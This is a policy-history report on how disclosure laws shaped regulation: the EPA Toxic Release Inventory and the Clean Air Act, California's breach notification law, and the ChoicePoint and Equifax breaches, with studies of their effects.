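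Companies had to file their first forms by July 1, 1988, but the database was not ready until the following year. Some companies used the interval to present the numbers themselves. In *Your Right To Know What You Breathe And Drink*, the journalist Cristine Russell (1988) describes how Monsanto, a St. Louis chemical company, spent more than a year preparing slide shows and videotapes and testing its message on focus groups. In late June it announced its totals and promised to cut its air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1991. Newspapers in St. Louis and Chicago put the promise in their headlines.

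Elsewhere the early disclosures drew little attention. Chemical companies in Port Arthur, Texas, held a press luncheon to present their emissions, but almost no reporters came because they were covering a court case about a plan by thousands of hippies to camp in the woods over the Fourth of July weekend. Russell found that the public had reacted remarkably little by November 1988, partly because people could barely access the figures yet.

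National totals changed this. On March 22, 1989, the National Wildlife Federation published *Danger Downwind*, which used an EPA data summary to rank the states by toxic air emissions, with Texas first and Louisiana second. The same day, Texas congressman Mickey Leland (1989) told a press conference that industry was releasing 2.4 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and demanded stronger legislation. Three weeks later, EPA (1989) issued its own totals for 1987.

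| Where the chemicals went in 1987 | Billion pounds |
| --- | --- |
| Streams and other bodies of water | 9.7 |
| Underground wells | 3.2 |
| Air | 2.7 |
| Off-site treatment and disposal | 2.6 |
| Landfills | 2.4 |
| Municipal wastewater plants | 1.9 |
| **Total** | **22.5** |

Officials called the report "startling", according to the *Los Angeles Times* (1989). The event was the report's publication, rather than any change in the air or water that week. The emissions were at least fifteen months old, and the factories had known their own figures since the previous summer.

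Local versions followed. *L.A. County Firms Blamed for 40% of Toxic Emissions*, in the same newspaper, reported the California Public Interest Research Group's calculation that Los Angeles County companies were responsible for 40 percent of the state's toxic emissions. A congressional report found that the New York metropolitan area released more toxic chemicals into the air than 36 states did.

The headline total was a poor measure of danger. Several companies told Russell that more than 90 percent of their water discharges consisted of sodium sulfate, a salt that they said posed little risk. The total for 1988 was 6.2 billion pounds, almost three-quarters lower than the year before, but the two figures are not comparable because the first totals included chemicals that the EPA later took off the list.

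The air figure made the strongest political impression. In 1985 Henry Waxman, a California congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on health and the environment, had estimated toxic air emissions at 80 million pounds a year. Industry "went haywire", he recalled, and denounced the number as "environmental paranoia". The companies' own reports now totaled more than thirty times as much, including 886 million pounds from the chemical industry alone.

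### How much the data mattered to the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set standards for them. Twenty years later, the agency had listed eight and regulated seven. In *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, Garrett and Winner (1992) attribute the delay partly to a belief that toxic emissions chiefly affected workers inside the plants, whom another agency already protected. Citing a 1989 Senate committee report, they write that the first inventory showed the real extent of the emissions nationwide and increased public pressure to regulate them.

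The second reason was a legal deadlock. The 1970 act required standards that protected health with "an ample margin of safety". Because the EPA had found no safe level of exposure to carcinogens, some environmental groups concluded that the law required zero emissions, which would have shut down major industries. A federal appeals court rejected this reading in 1987, but also barred the agency from considering cost when deciding what level of emissions was safe.

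The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 removed both obstacles. Congress itself listed 189 substances and told the EPA to base its standards on the best available controls. Existing plants would have to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12 percent in their category. The agency had ten years to finish the standards and was to deal later with any serious risk that remained.

The clearest statement about the inventory's influence comes from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. In *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, Peach (1991) told a Senate subcommittee that the amendments' sponsors had successfully used the air data to show that more pollutants needed regulation. The EPA used the data in the same way. *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* records that the agency's administrator, William Reilly, urged Congress to pass the bill quickly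 when the EPA published the 1988 figures.

There were other causes too. Congress was already debating a new Clean Air Act in 1988, and Senator Frank Lautenberg, who had helped write section 313, said openly that he hoped the figures would strengthen the case for its air-toxics provisions. According to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*, the bill President Bush proposed in June 1989 built on congressional proposals from earlier in the decade and also dealt with acid rain and urban smog. In 1990, while the bill was still before Congress, Waxman and another congressman also released new evidence on air toxics, separate EPA estimates of the cancer risk around 167 plants, according to *America's 167 Most Dangerous Polluters*, an April 1990 issue of Rachel's Hazardous Waste News.

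The 1990 act would have had strong support without the inventory, so the inventory probably did not produce it. The inventory more likely contributed to the air-toxics title, by making it very hard to argue that the problem was small. It could not settle the dispute over safe levels. Congress needed the technology standard for that, and environmental groups were already proposing a version of it when the figures came out.

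Peach reported that Massachusetts and Oregon had used the data to pass stricter state laws, and that Massachusetts aimed to halve its toxic waste by 1997.

### Investors and the companies they punished

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether journalists and investors learned anything new from the first release of the inventory's data. Newspapers were more likely to write about a company's pollution if it had reported higher air emissions or off-site waste shipments. Hamilton also calculated abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return on a given day and the return expected given the movement of the whole market. Companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns when the data came out in June 1989, and lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the first day.

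That is a small loss for a large manufacturer, but it came from information alone, since the companies had broken no law by emitting the chemicals. It may be an underestimate, because share prices react to surprises, and by June investors had already seen national totals, local rankings and some companies' own announcements. The result doesn't show what worried investors. They may have expected customers to object, or just a Clean Air Act that would cost these companies money.

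Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the data came out later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industry. Konar and Cohen considered this consistent with the view that financial markets can give companies strong incentives to pollute less.

The finding does not prove that the fall in share price caused the cuts. A company whose figures shocked investors may have been unusually wasteful, with more inexpensive ways to reduce its emissions. The cuts are also calculated from the same self-reported data as the original figures, so a company that wanted to look cleaner had a reason to lower its estimates as well as reduce its emissions.

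### Whether pollution fell

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999. In *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, Fung and O'Rourke credit the inventory with most of the decline up to 1995. They call the mechanism "populist maximin regulation", meaning that public pressure concentrates on the worst performers.

Graham and Miller are more cautious. Releases fell 37 percent in the first five years but only 10 percent in the next five. EPA officials said that companies had made the cheap and quick changes first, and that the booming economy of the 1990s then made further cuts harder. Trends also differed widely between industries, with releases falling 56 percent in the chemical industry and rising 62 percent in the food and beverage industry. Because 50 of almost 21,000 factories accounted for 31 percent of releases in 1999,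 a closure or a new filter at a few sites could change the national figure.

Some of the decline came from changes in reporting rather than real reductions. For example, factories had to report recycling but not "in-process recovery", so a factory could lower its reported waste by relabelling one as the other. Natan and Miller (1998, cited in Graham and Miller) found that such changes explained half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994. Reporting changes could also increase the figures. Some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold when the pulp and paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994.

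Hardly anyone checked the reports. Peach testified that EPA regional offices had reviewed data quality at just 27 of the more than 19,000 factories that filed for 1988. At least 10,000 others had probably broken the law by not filing, and by March 1990 the agency had issued only 209 civil complaints. Waxman later requested an investigation by the minority staff of the House Government Reform Committee, which found that oil refineries vastly under-reported leaks from their valves. The unreported leaks added more than 15 million pounds of toxic pollutants to the air each year.

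The 1990 act makes the inventory's own effect harder to isolate because it required controls on many of the same emissions. But the first group of standards was not due until late 1992, and existing plants could have up to three years to comply. Much of the early decline came before the standards took effect, although some companies may have acted in anticipation of them. Disclosure probably did lead to real cuts, mostly in the first years, but nobody can say how much of the 46 percent they make up.

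Ordinary citizens played a smaller part than Congress had hoped. In three counties with high emissions, the General Accounting Office found that more than half of the residents it polled did not know the data were public. Private individuals made up only 8 percent of the database's users in its first fifteen months. Environmental groups used it heavily and passed the results to reporters, so the public mostly learned of the figures second-hand.

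An annual report surprises people less after the first year, and Downs's attention cycle would predict declining interest. New ways of presenting the data could revive it. In April 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where the data were mostly old but people could type in their zip code and see the polluters in their county. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical industry's trade association warned its members that they would have to make further cuts.

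### Why diffuse emissions became news

Four features of the inventory's design helped turn scattered emissions into a news story. The first is that it names the source. Waxman's 1985 estimate was easy to attack because it came from a politician. The 1989 figures came from the companies themselves, so they could dispute what the amounts meant but not the amounts. Monsanto, for instance, said that its emissions posed no health risk to its neighbours. This was a weaker version of the defence that the nuclear industry had after Three Mile Island, when it could deny that there had been any real harm.

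The second feature was that the numbers were comparable. Every factory reported the same chemicals in pounds on the same form, so a journalist could rank companies, counties or states without being a chemist. But a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a potent carcinogen, so companies had no incentive to cut the most dangerous emissions first. They could also improve their ranking by switching to a toxic chemical that was not on the list.

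The figures also covered local factories, which are easier to picture than a national total of 2.7 billion pounds, and one federal data release gave every local newspaper its own story. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, examined 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that a plant's emissions got more press coverage when more newspapers were nearby. Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, found that additional inventory data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution, although earlier research had found no effect on their behavior.

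Finally, the data come out on a schedule. Publication informs policymakers and the public at about the same time, which is the condition that silent failures otherwise don't meet. Data breach notices arrive whenever a company discovers a theft, and confidential reports of AI incidents may never have a public date. A known date lets reporters and campaigners prepare, and it puts pressure on companies beforehand, as Monsanto's pledge showed. *The Power of Publicity* (2002), published by the Brookings Institution, recounts that the lawyer Louis Brandeis, whose writings of 1913 inspired later disclosure laws, wanted publicity to work as "a continuous remedial measure". The yearly list had this effect on executives, but it also made them impatient. According to Graham and Miller, those who decided to act wanted above all to get off the list before the next one appeared, so they preferred quick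 substitutions and better maintenance to redesigning their products.

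## California's breach notification law and the ChoicePoint case

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people when someone has taken their data. California passed the first such state law in 2002, after an intruder got into a server that held state employees' payroll records. In February 2005 the law forced ChoicePoint to reveal that it had sold personal records to fraudsters, and within about four years most other states had similar laws.

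### The Teale Data Center intrusion

On April 5, 2002, an intruder broke into a server at the Teale Data Center, which ran computers for the California government. The server held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions of about 265,000 state employees. Employers and lenders use Social Security numbers to identify Americans, so a thief with someone's number may be able to open a credit account in that person's name.

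The state controller's office, which runs the payroll, noticed the intrusion during a routine security check on May 7 (Associated Press, 2002). Officials announced it on May 24, 49 days after the intrusion, according to UC Davis' *UC not impacted by recent hacking of controller files*. Nobody in the government knew for the first 32 days, and for the other 17 some officials knew but the employees did not.

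It was unclear whether the intruder had taken anything. The county sheriff, Lou Blanas, said there was no sign of theft. State senators later heard that people in Germany had tried to get into one employee's bank accounts, and that someone had tried to change the address on another's credit card account. Those attempts may have been unrelated to the intrusion.

Unlike most victims of a data breach, these people shared an employer and had unions. "There's a lot of people screaming," a representative of the state's engineers told the Associated Press, and another union blamed the controller. The victims also included Governor Gray Davis and all 120 members of the state legislature. One early effect was that California's regional computer crime squads escaped a threatened 30 percent budget cut after the intrusion became public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyber Crime Fighters Escape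 Funding Cut*.

### Whether lawmakers acted because they were victims

Joseph Simitian, then a first-term member of the State Assembly, believed that his colleagues' own exposure helped immeasurably to pass the law. After they received the letter about the breach, he recalled, the issue "was now real, and it was personal". His account appears in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). It is a good example of the personal experience that Kingdon thought could push a problem onto the agenda, but the legislative records only partly support Simitian's account.

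The proposal to require breach notification predated the intrusion. In February 2002, less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, Simitian asked two privacy lawyers about a bill that would make websites post a privacy policy and follow it. One of them, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested adding a duty to tell people about security breaches. The other, Chris Kelly, expected huge resistance but thought the clause could serve as a bargaining chip. Simitian added it to his bill, AB 2297. On May 6, Joe Simitian's office (2002) announced that a committee would hear the bill the next day, the same day the controller's staff discovered the intrusion.

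News of the breach did not immediately produce strong support in the legislature. A week after the announcement, the Assembly passed AB 2297 by 42 votes to 28, only one more than it needed, and Joe Simitian's office complained of aggressive lobbying. The vote is an imperfect measure of the breach's effect, because members may have disliked the bill's rules on privacy policies more than its breach clause. Many also may not yet have received their own letters about the breach, since a memo to state personnel officers by Morgenstern (2002) suggests that the mailing was still reaching employees' homes in June.

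Senator Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, held a hearing on the intrusion in early June and wanted to sponsor his own breach bill. He and Simitian agreed to sponsor identical bills, each replacing the text of an older bill. Peace used SB 1386, and Simitian used AB 700, an abandoned bill on digital signatures. Both became law, so the California code contained the same provisions twice until 2008.

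The votes on Peace's bill, listed in Plural Policy's *SB 1386*, show that opposition lasted well into August:

| Date in 2002 | Stage | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 | First Assembly committee | 9 | 3 |
| August 6 | Consumer protection committee | 7 | 1 |
| August 15 | Appropriations committee | 16 | 7 |
| August 26 | Full Assembly, after further amendments | 78 | 0 |
| August 30 | Senate, accepting the Assembly's changes | 39 | 0 |

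The seven members who voted no on August 15 had been exposed like everyone else, so exposure alone can't explain why the opposition disappeared eleven days later. Concessions probably explain more. In June the Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents investment funds, had told Peace that the bill would cost Californians millions of dollars a year without reducing identity theft. The sponsors then narrowed the definition of personal information, allowed cheaper forms of notice and delayed the start by six months. Simitian also thought it helped that the bill covered state agencies, because Republicans wary of regulating business were happy to criticize an unresponsive bureaucracy.

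The intrusion made more difference to the bill's speed and sponsorship. Without it, Peace would not have held his hearing, and breach notice might have remained one clause in a website privacy bill that had barely passed one house. The law doesn't mention Teale. Its stated justification is an indicator, a 108 percent rise in the identity theft cases that the Los Angeles County sheriff received in 2000.

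### How the law works

The law took effect on July 1, 2003. It applies to state agencies, and to any person or business that operates in California and owns or licenses computerised personal data. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) set out the duty as follows:

1. **The data must be on a list.** The law covers a person's name in combination with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a bank or card number plus any code required to use it. Information that is lawfully available in public records does not count.
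2. **The data must be unencrypted.** An organisation that has lost only encrypted data, which a thief can't read without a key, does not have to notify anyone.
3. **Somebody must have acquired the data without authority.** It is enough that the organisation reasonably believes this happened. An employee who obtains data in good faith for the organisation's purposes has not caused a breach.
4. **The organisation must notify every affected Californian.** It must do so "without unreasonable delay", but it may first determine how far the breach went and secure the system. It can also wait if the police decide that notice would impede a criminal investigation.
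5. **The notice is normally a letter or an electronic message.** If individual notices would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, the organisation may instead send emails, post a notice on its website and inform the statewide media.

A company that stores data for somebody else must tell the owner immediately. Customers harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

The original law set no deadline in days and did not require organisations to tell the state. A 2011 amendment by Simitian specified what a notice must contain, after a survey found that 28 percent of recipients did not understand what the breach might mean for them. According to Santa Clara County (2023), it also made organisations send the attorney general a copy if a breach affected more than 500 Californians, so that law enforcement could see patterns across the state. The California Legislature's analysis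 of SB 446, a 2025 bill, describes a deadline of 30 days from discovery.

Many other states added a risk-of-harm threshold, which lets an organisation skip the notice if it concludes the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. Federal guidance for financial institutions uses a similar test of "substantial harm or inconvenience", as the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Models of data breach notification laws* explains. Thresholds reduce pointless warnings, but the organisation that lost the data makes the first judgement, and early on it will often have no evidence of misuse.

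### Breaches the law does not reach

A thief can do serious damage with data that is not on the list. Simitian's 2002 text did not cover medical records, and California's change to the law on disclosing medical information took effect only in 2008. In 2019, a state legislator was still trying to add biometric data, such as fingerprints and iris images, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1130* (2019). The original list also leaves out private messages, as well as trade secrets, including source code and AI model weights, which are not personal information.

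The encryption exemption was partly meant to encourage encryption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1035* (2019) notes that organisations could avoid the duty to notify by encrypting their data. But until 2017 the exemption applied even if the intruder had also stolen the key, in which case encryption gives no protection.

The law has a larger gap when data is copied without leaving evidence. An organisation must give notice only once it knows of a breach or reasonably believes one has occurred, and the text of SB 1386 does not require it to monitor its systems. A company with poor logs may therefore never have to notify anyone, while a more careful competitor will have more breaches to report.

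The duty to notify was narrow enough that the Teale intrusion, which helped to pass the law, would have been a borderline case under it. Investigators had evidence that someone entered the server but none that anyone took the file. Simitian says the sponsors changed the wording to protect businesses when somebody "accessed" information without acquiring it, and a lawyer could have argued that this was such a case. Even if the law had required notice, the 17 days between discovery and announcement might have counted as reasonable, and the law would have done nothing about the 32 days before the discovery.

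### How the ChoicePoint theft became public

ChoicePoint, based in Georgia, was a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. It held about 19 billion public records and sold reports to employers, insurers, landlords and government agencies. The thieves bought records from ChoicePoint without having to break into its computers. They set up some 50 fictitious businesses and opened accounts as ordinary customers, according to InformationWeek's *Law Requires ChoicePoint To Disclose Fraud*.

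ChoicePoint learned of the fraud by October 2004, when the Los Angeles County sheriff's department was investigating an identity theft case. CBS News reported that deputies arrested Olatunji Oluwatosin on October 27 as he went to collect a fax supposedly from ChoicePoint. The people whose records he had bought heard nothing for more than three months.

In early February 2005, ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 people, all of them in California, because no other state required it to tell anyone. A spokesman said there was no evidence that the problem had spread further. Security experts scoffed at this claim, according to the Herald-Standard's *Calls for federal regulation grow with data retailer scandal*, and politicians in other states demanded equal treatment for their own residents. On February 16, the company announced that it would write to another 110,000 people.

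Accounts differ on why ChoicePoint decided to widen its notices. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) credits pressure from the attorneys general of 19 states. But the Arizona Attorney General announced their joint letter on February 18, two days after ChoicePoint had said it would widen its notices. In the Associated Press' *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005), ChoicePoint attributed the decision to sheriff's investigators telling it that the ring appeared to operate nationally. The outcry presumably mattered too, but the letter probably did not prompt the decision by itself.

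Congress took up the matter within a month. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Protecting Consumers' Data* (2005) records a March 15 hearing at which the heads of ChoicePoint and LexisNexis, another data broker, testified. The subcommittee's chairman, Cliff Stearns of Florida, called for Congress to consider a uniform national notification rule. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois said that 700 people whose records the fraudsters had bought were already victims of identity theft, and that 5,025 of those at risk lived in her state. Figures like that made a national data theft a local issue, much as the pollution inventory had let newspapers report on factories in their own areas.

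In January 2006 ChoicePoint settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and $5 million in compensation, check that its customers were legitimate, and have outside experts audit its security every other year until 2026. The FTC said more than 163,000 people were affected, over four times the number who got the first letters. The $10 million penalty was the largest civil fine the agency had ever imposed, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted on TeachPrivacy. ChoicePoint later paid $500,000 to a group of states and promised to screen more of its customers, as the Washington State Attorney General announced.

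The FTC based its case on existing consumer and privacy laws. California's law exposed ChoicePoint's conduct but gave the agency no new powers.

### From one state to fifty

Most states adopted breach notification laws in the four years after ChoicePoint's letters. In April 2005 California was still the only state with one, though 26 others were considering it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Regan (2009), in *Federal Security Breach Notifications*, counted 44 states with laws by June 2009, and Joerling, in *Data Breach Notification Laws*, counted 46 soon afterwards. Bisogni, in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, named the four states still without one.

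| Date | States with a notification law |
| --- | --- |
| July 2003 | 1 (California's law takes effect) |
| April 2005 | 1, with 26 more considering proposals |
| June 2009 | 44 |
| About 2010 | 46 (all but Alabama, Kentucky, New Mexico and South Dakota) |
| 2018 | 50 |

The first states to react moved fast. Days after ChoicePoint's disclosure, a Georgia legislator proposed a bill modelled on California's law to regulate data brokers, and the state Senate had passed it by early April. Washington's law took effect in July. Members of Congress introduced almost twenty breach notification bills in the same two-year term, and three committees held hearings in the first year, but no general federal law followed.

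The new laws differed from one another. *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (Bingisser, 2008) is a guide for companies that had to comply with many versions at once. Industry groups that might have opposed any notification rule began asking Congress for a single national one, because it would at least be simpler than dozens of state laws.

### Did the disclosure law cause the other laws?

California's law may have turned the hidden ChoicePoint theft into a focusing event, which may then have led other states to adopt similar laws. Joanne McNabb, who ran California's privacy office, told Pew that nobody would have known about the theft without the law. The security expert Bruce Schneier likewise wrote in *ChoicePoint* that the story would never have become public otherwise.

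The theft might have become public without the law, since Oluwatosin was in jail and a reporter could have found his case in a Los Angeles court. But more than three months after his arrest, it still wasn't national news. ChoicePoint's behaviour is better evidence of the law's effect. The company at first warned only victims in California, the state that required it. Because the same ring had stolen the data of victims elsewhere in the same theft, this is about as close to a controlled comparison as a single case can offer.

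Disclosure alone may not have been enough to cause the outcry. In *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, Skinner lists several large breaches that became public in early 2003, before California's duty to notify began. One involved eight million credit card numbers from a data processing centre in Nebraska. In another, a stolen computer held the Social Security numbers and health records of 500,000 Defense Department employees. Both breaches were much larger than ChoicePoint's, yet two years later no other state had passed a notification law.

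ChoicePoint was different partly because California's law required it to notify only Californians. People elsewhere had reason to suspect that the company might be hiding something from them, and politicians in the other 49 states had a simple complaint to make on behalf of their voters. The company was also easy to blame, because it had sold the records itself, to criminals posing as customers, and most of the people in them had never chosen to deal with it. A national rule would have required the company to notify every victim at once, and might well have caused less anger.

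The earliest bills followed ChoicePoint closely enough to make the connection convincing. Georgia's bill came before LexisNexis announced in March that con artists had accessed the records of 32,000 people. In Alaska, Gara and Coghill opened their case for *HB 226* with the ChoicePoint theft. They complained that 251 Alaskans had learned of it months late, and said they had modelled the bill on California's law. Few of these legislators can have been victims, so bills elsewhere did not need the personal exposure that helped in Sacramento.

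Other causes probably mattered more for the states that acted later. Regan cites a count of eighty breaches in eight months of 2005, which involved more than 50 million people and companies including Bank of America and Citibank. Americans were also already worried about identity theft. The FTC had estimated that almost ten million people discovered in a single year that they were victims. O'Donovan found that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem, which fits this period better than the idea of one decisive event.

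California's law helped produce the run of breach reports after ChoicePoint that persuaded other states to copy it, so those breaches are not a fully independent explanation for the law's spread. A national company that lost data in 2005 almost certainly had customers in California and had to tell them, and after ChoicePoint it would have been risky to tell only them.

California's law was also easy to copy because the state had already settled the arguments about encryption, delaying notice for police investigations, and the cost of notices. Having that text to start from may also have narrowed what other states considered. Chris Hoofnagle of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Pew in 2005 that a credit freeze was "much more important than notice". A freeze blocks lenders from seeing a person's credit record, which makes it hard for a thief to borrow in that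 person's name. Nineteen states were considering freeze laws that year, but 26 were considering notice laws, after a scandal that centered on ChoicePoint's failure to notify people.

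## Equifax and the effects of two decades of breach notices

Equifax is one of three large American credit bureaus, companies that keep records of people's debts and sell them to lenders. In 2017 intruders copied data on about 147 million people from its systems. All but two states had a breach notification law by then, so Equifax could not warn people in one state and ignore the rest, as ChoicePoint had tried to do. The breach led to hearings, the chief executive's departure, free credit freezes and a very large settlement, but by late 2026 Congress still had not passed a general federal law on breaches or data security.

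### How the breach became known

The attackers got in on May 13, 2017, through a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. The site's software had a known flaw that Equifax had not patched, though a fix had been available since March. Over 76 days the attackers ran at least 9,000 queries on 51 databases, according to Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach* (2018). They took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers.

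Equifax's device for inspecting the site's encrypted traffic had stopped doing so months earlier, when a digital certificate expired. Staff replaced the certificate on July 29, saw suspicious traffic and took the site offline the next day. GAO's *Actions Taken by Equifax and Federal Agencies* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, likewise credits the discovery to Equifax's own system administrators. The company told the public about the breach on September 7.

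The disclosure lag was 117 days. Equifax didn't know about the breach for the first 77 days, then waited another 40 before telling the public. Since January 2026, California has required notice within 30 days of discovery, which would have brought the announcement forward by only ten days. Renewing the certificate on time might have brought it forward by more than two months. The 40-day delay also let Jun Ying, an Equifax executive who worked out what had happened, sell his shares before the announcement. He later went to prison for insider trading.

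### What the breach changed

The Equifax breach behaved much like a focusing event once the company disclosed it. Equifax's shares lost about a third of their value in just over a week. Its chief executive, Richard Smith, retired on September 26 and spent early October answering questions from House and Senate committees. Much of the federal response came in such hearings, where members criticised the company and explored a national notification law, according to FCW's *Federal agencies reacted unevenly to Equifax breach* (2018). Meanwhile, agencies that relied on the same personal data were unsure who was coordinating the government's response.

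Congress did make one change that helped consumers directly. A law of May 2018 made credit freezes free nationwide, where the bureaus could previously charge for them in many states. Chris Hoofnagle had ranked freezes above notices thirteen years earlier, after ChoicePoint. The provision was a small part of a law meant mainly to loosen rules for banks. Supporters of free freezes could attach it to a bill that already had a majority, much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. The cost also fell on three unpopular companies.

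Penalties took longer. CBS News reported that a year after the disclosure, no federal agency had announced any enforcement action. Eight states had obtained a consent order requiring Equifax to improve its security, but the company admitted no wrongdoing in it. In July 2019 Equifax settled with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and nearly all the states for at least $575 million and up to $700 million. ChoicePoint had paid the FTC $15 million. In both cases, the authorities relied on existing laws.

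Two more ambitious proposals failed. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner proposed a bill to make credit bureaus liable for breaches. It would have cost Equifax at least $1.5 billion, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Warren and Cummings Release New GAO Report on Major Failures by Equifax*. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican, proposed basic notification standards for financial companies.

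### Stolen data that never resurfaced

In February 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the 2017 Equifax breach. Prosecutors said the four had routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files daily. The FBI's deputy director said at the time that investigators had seen no evidence of anyone using the data, although people who read about the breach in 2017 had reason to expect a wave of identity theft.

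If the charges are right, the most likely use of the data was espionage. A foreign intelligence agency could combine Equifax's records with other stolen files to find, for example, an official with heavy debts. The official would probably never learn why a recruiter had approached them, and the other 147 million people would notice nothing. They learned from the disclosure that somebody had copied their data, but not whether or how this had harmed them.

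The remedies were also designed for a different crime, identity theft. A credit freeze does nothing against espionage, and espionage would not show up in the identity theft statistics that most studies of breach notification use to measure harm.

### Why there is no federal breach law

Federal rules cover breaches in some sectors, such as health care and banking, and Congress has passed a separate reporting law for critical infrastructure. It has not passed a general statute, mainly because of two disputes.

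The older one is about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Companies want a single national rule to replace the state ones, while states don't want to lose stronger protections. When calls for a federal law grew after Equifax, the attorneys general of 32 states objected, according to PubKGroup's *Attorneys General Stress Need for State Data Breach Laws*. Luetkemeyer's bill, for example, would have overridden stronger state laws, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center noted in *Government Report on One Year Anniversary of Equifax Breach Finds No Action* (2018).

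The success of the state laws probably made a federal one harder to pass. After ChoicePoint, politicians in 49 states could complain that their voters had no right to a warning. After Equifax, only those in Alabama and South Dakota could, and both states passed laws in March 2018. The remaining case for a federal law was mainly that complying with fifty state laws was inconvenient, which concerns companies more than voters.

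The second dispute is about a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies that break the law. Consumer groups argue that there are too few regulators to enforce the rules alone, while business groups expect many weak claims. *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the business case against both private lawsuits and exceptions to preemption.

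Both disputes became part of a larger argument over general privacy law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise that would have allowed limited private lawsuits and preserved a list of state laws. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but it never reached the floor. A similar bill failed in 2024. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer interviewed in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), blames some of these failures on lawmakers from California and other states who would not give up their states' laws.

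In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which offers no such compromise. It has no private right of action and would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Whether that includes breach notification laws is unclear:

- Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that it would invalidate them, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).
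- A congressional aide told S&P Global (2026) that the Republican bills were not meant to displace them.
- Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*, an analysis by a law firm, concludes that the wording could narrow or eliminate state claims over data breaches.

The bill's wording is a better guide than the aide's assurance, because courts would have to apply the wording. The bill requires companies to keep personal data reasonably secure, and a company could argue that a state's breach law relates to that requirement. In *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), the California Privacy Protection Agency asked Congress to set "a floor, not a ceiling". It also objected that the bill doesn't limit how long companies may keep data, since a thief can't steal records that a company has deleted.

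The bill's staff defended the ban on private lawsuits by saying that no state's comprehensive privacy law allows them. That is not quite true, because California's lets people sue after certain data breaches.

LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing by the end of the year was "vanishingly small", and named catastrophic AI risk as one of the competing priorities. The argument about state power has continued over a Senate proposal that would limit technology companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. Alan Butler criticised the proposal in EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published in November.

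### Do the laws reduce identity theft?

A breach notice may lead the recipient to freeze their credit or watch their bank account, and the prospect of having to send one may lead a company to protect its data better.

The best-known test is *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), which uses the FTC's figures on identity theft in each state from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in identity theft after a state's law took effect with the change over the same period in states that had no law yet. This controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends that affect all states equally.

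They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6 percent on average. Breaches caused at most 35 percent of known identity thefts, so if the estimate applies only to those, the laws reduced identity theft as a whole by about 2 percent. Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2007, put the reduction at 2 percent.

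The estimate may be too low because the FTC learns of identity theft from victims' complaints. Someone who gets a notice may check their accounts, find fraud they would otherwise have missed, and report it. So a law could prevent thefts and still increase the number of complaints.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that an average hides large differences between the laws. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic" state, a weighted mixture of other states whose identity theft rates had followed a similar path beforehand. The abstract on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog gives these results:

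| Provision | Effect on reported identity theft |
| --- | --- |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | Small |
| Right of individuals to sue | Small |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | About 10 percent lower |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | About 4 percent higher |

The last result may mean that trivial warnings lead people to ignore serious ones, or only that more warnings produce more complaints.

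The regulator result is more important because a regulator that receives every notice can see which companies keep losing data and investigate them, even if every customer throws the letter away. Congress has been deadlocked over whether to let people sue, and Kesari's figures suggest that this may matter less than either side thinks, although lawsuits under a general privacy bill would cover much more than late or missing notices.

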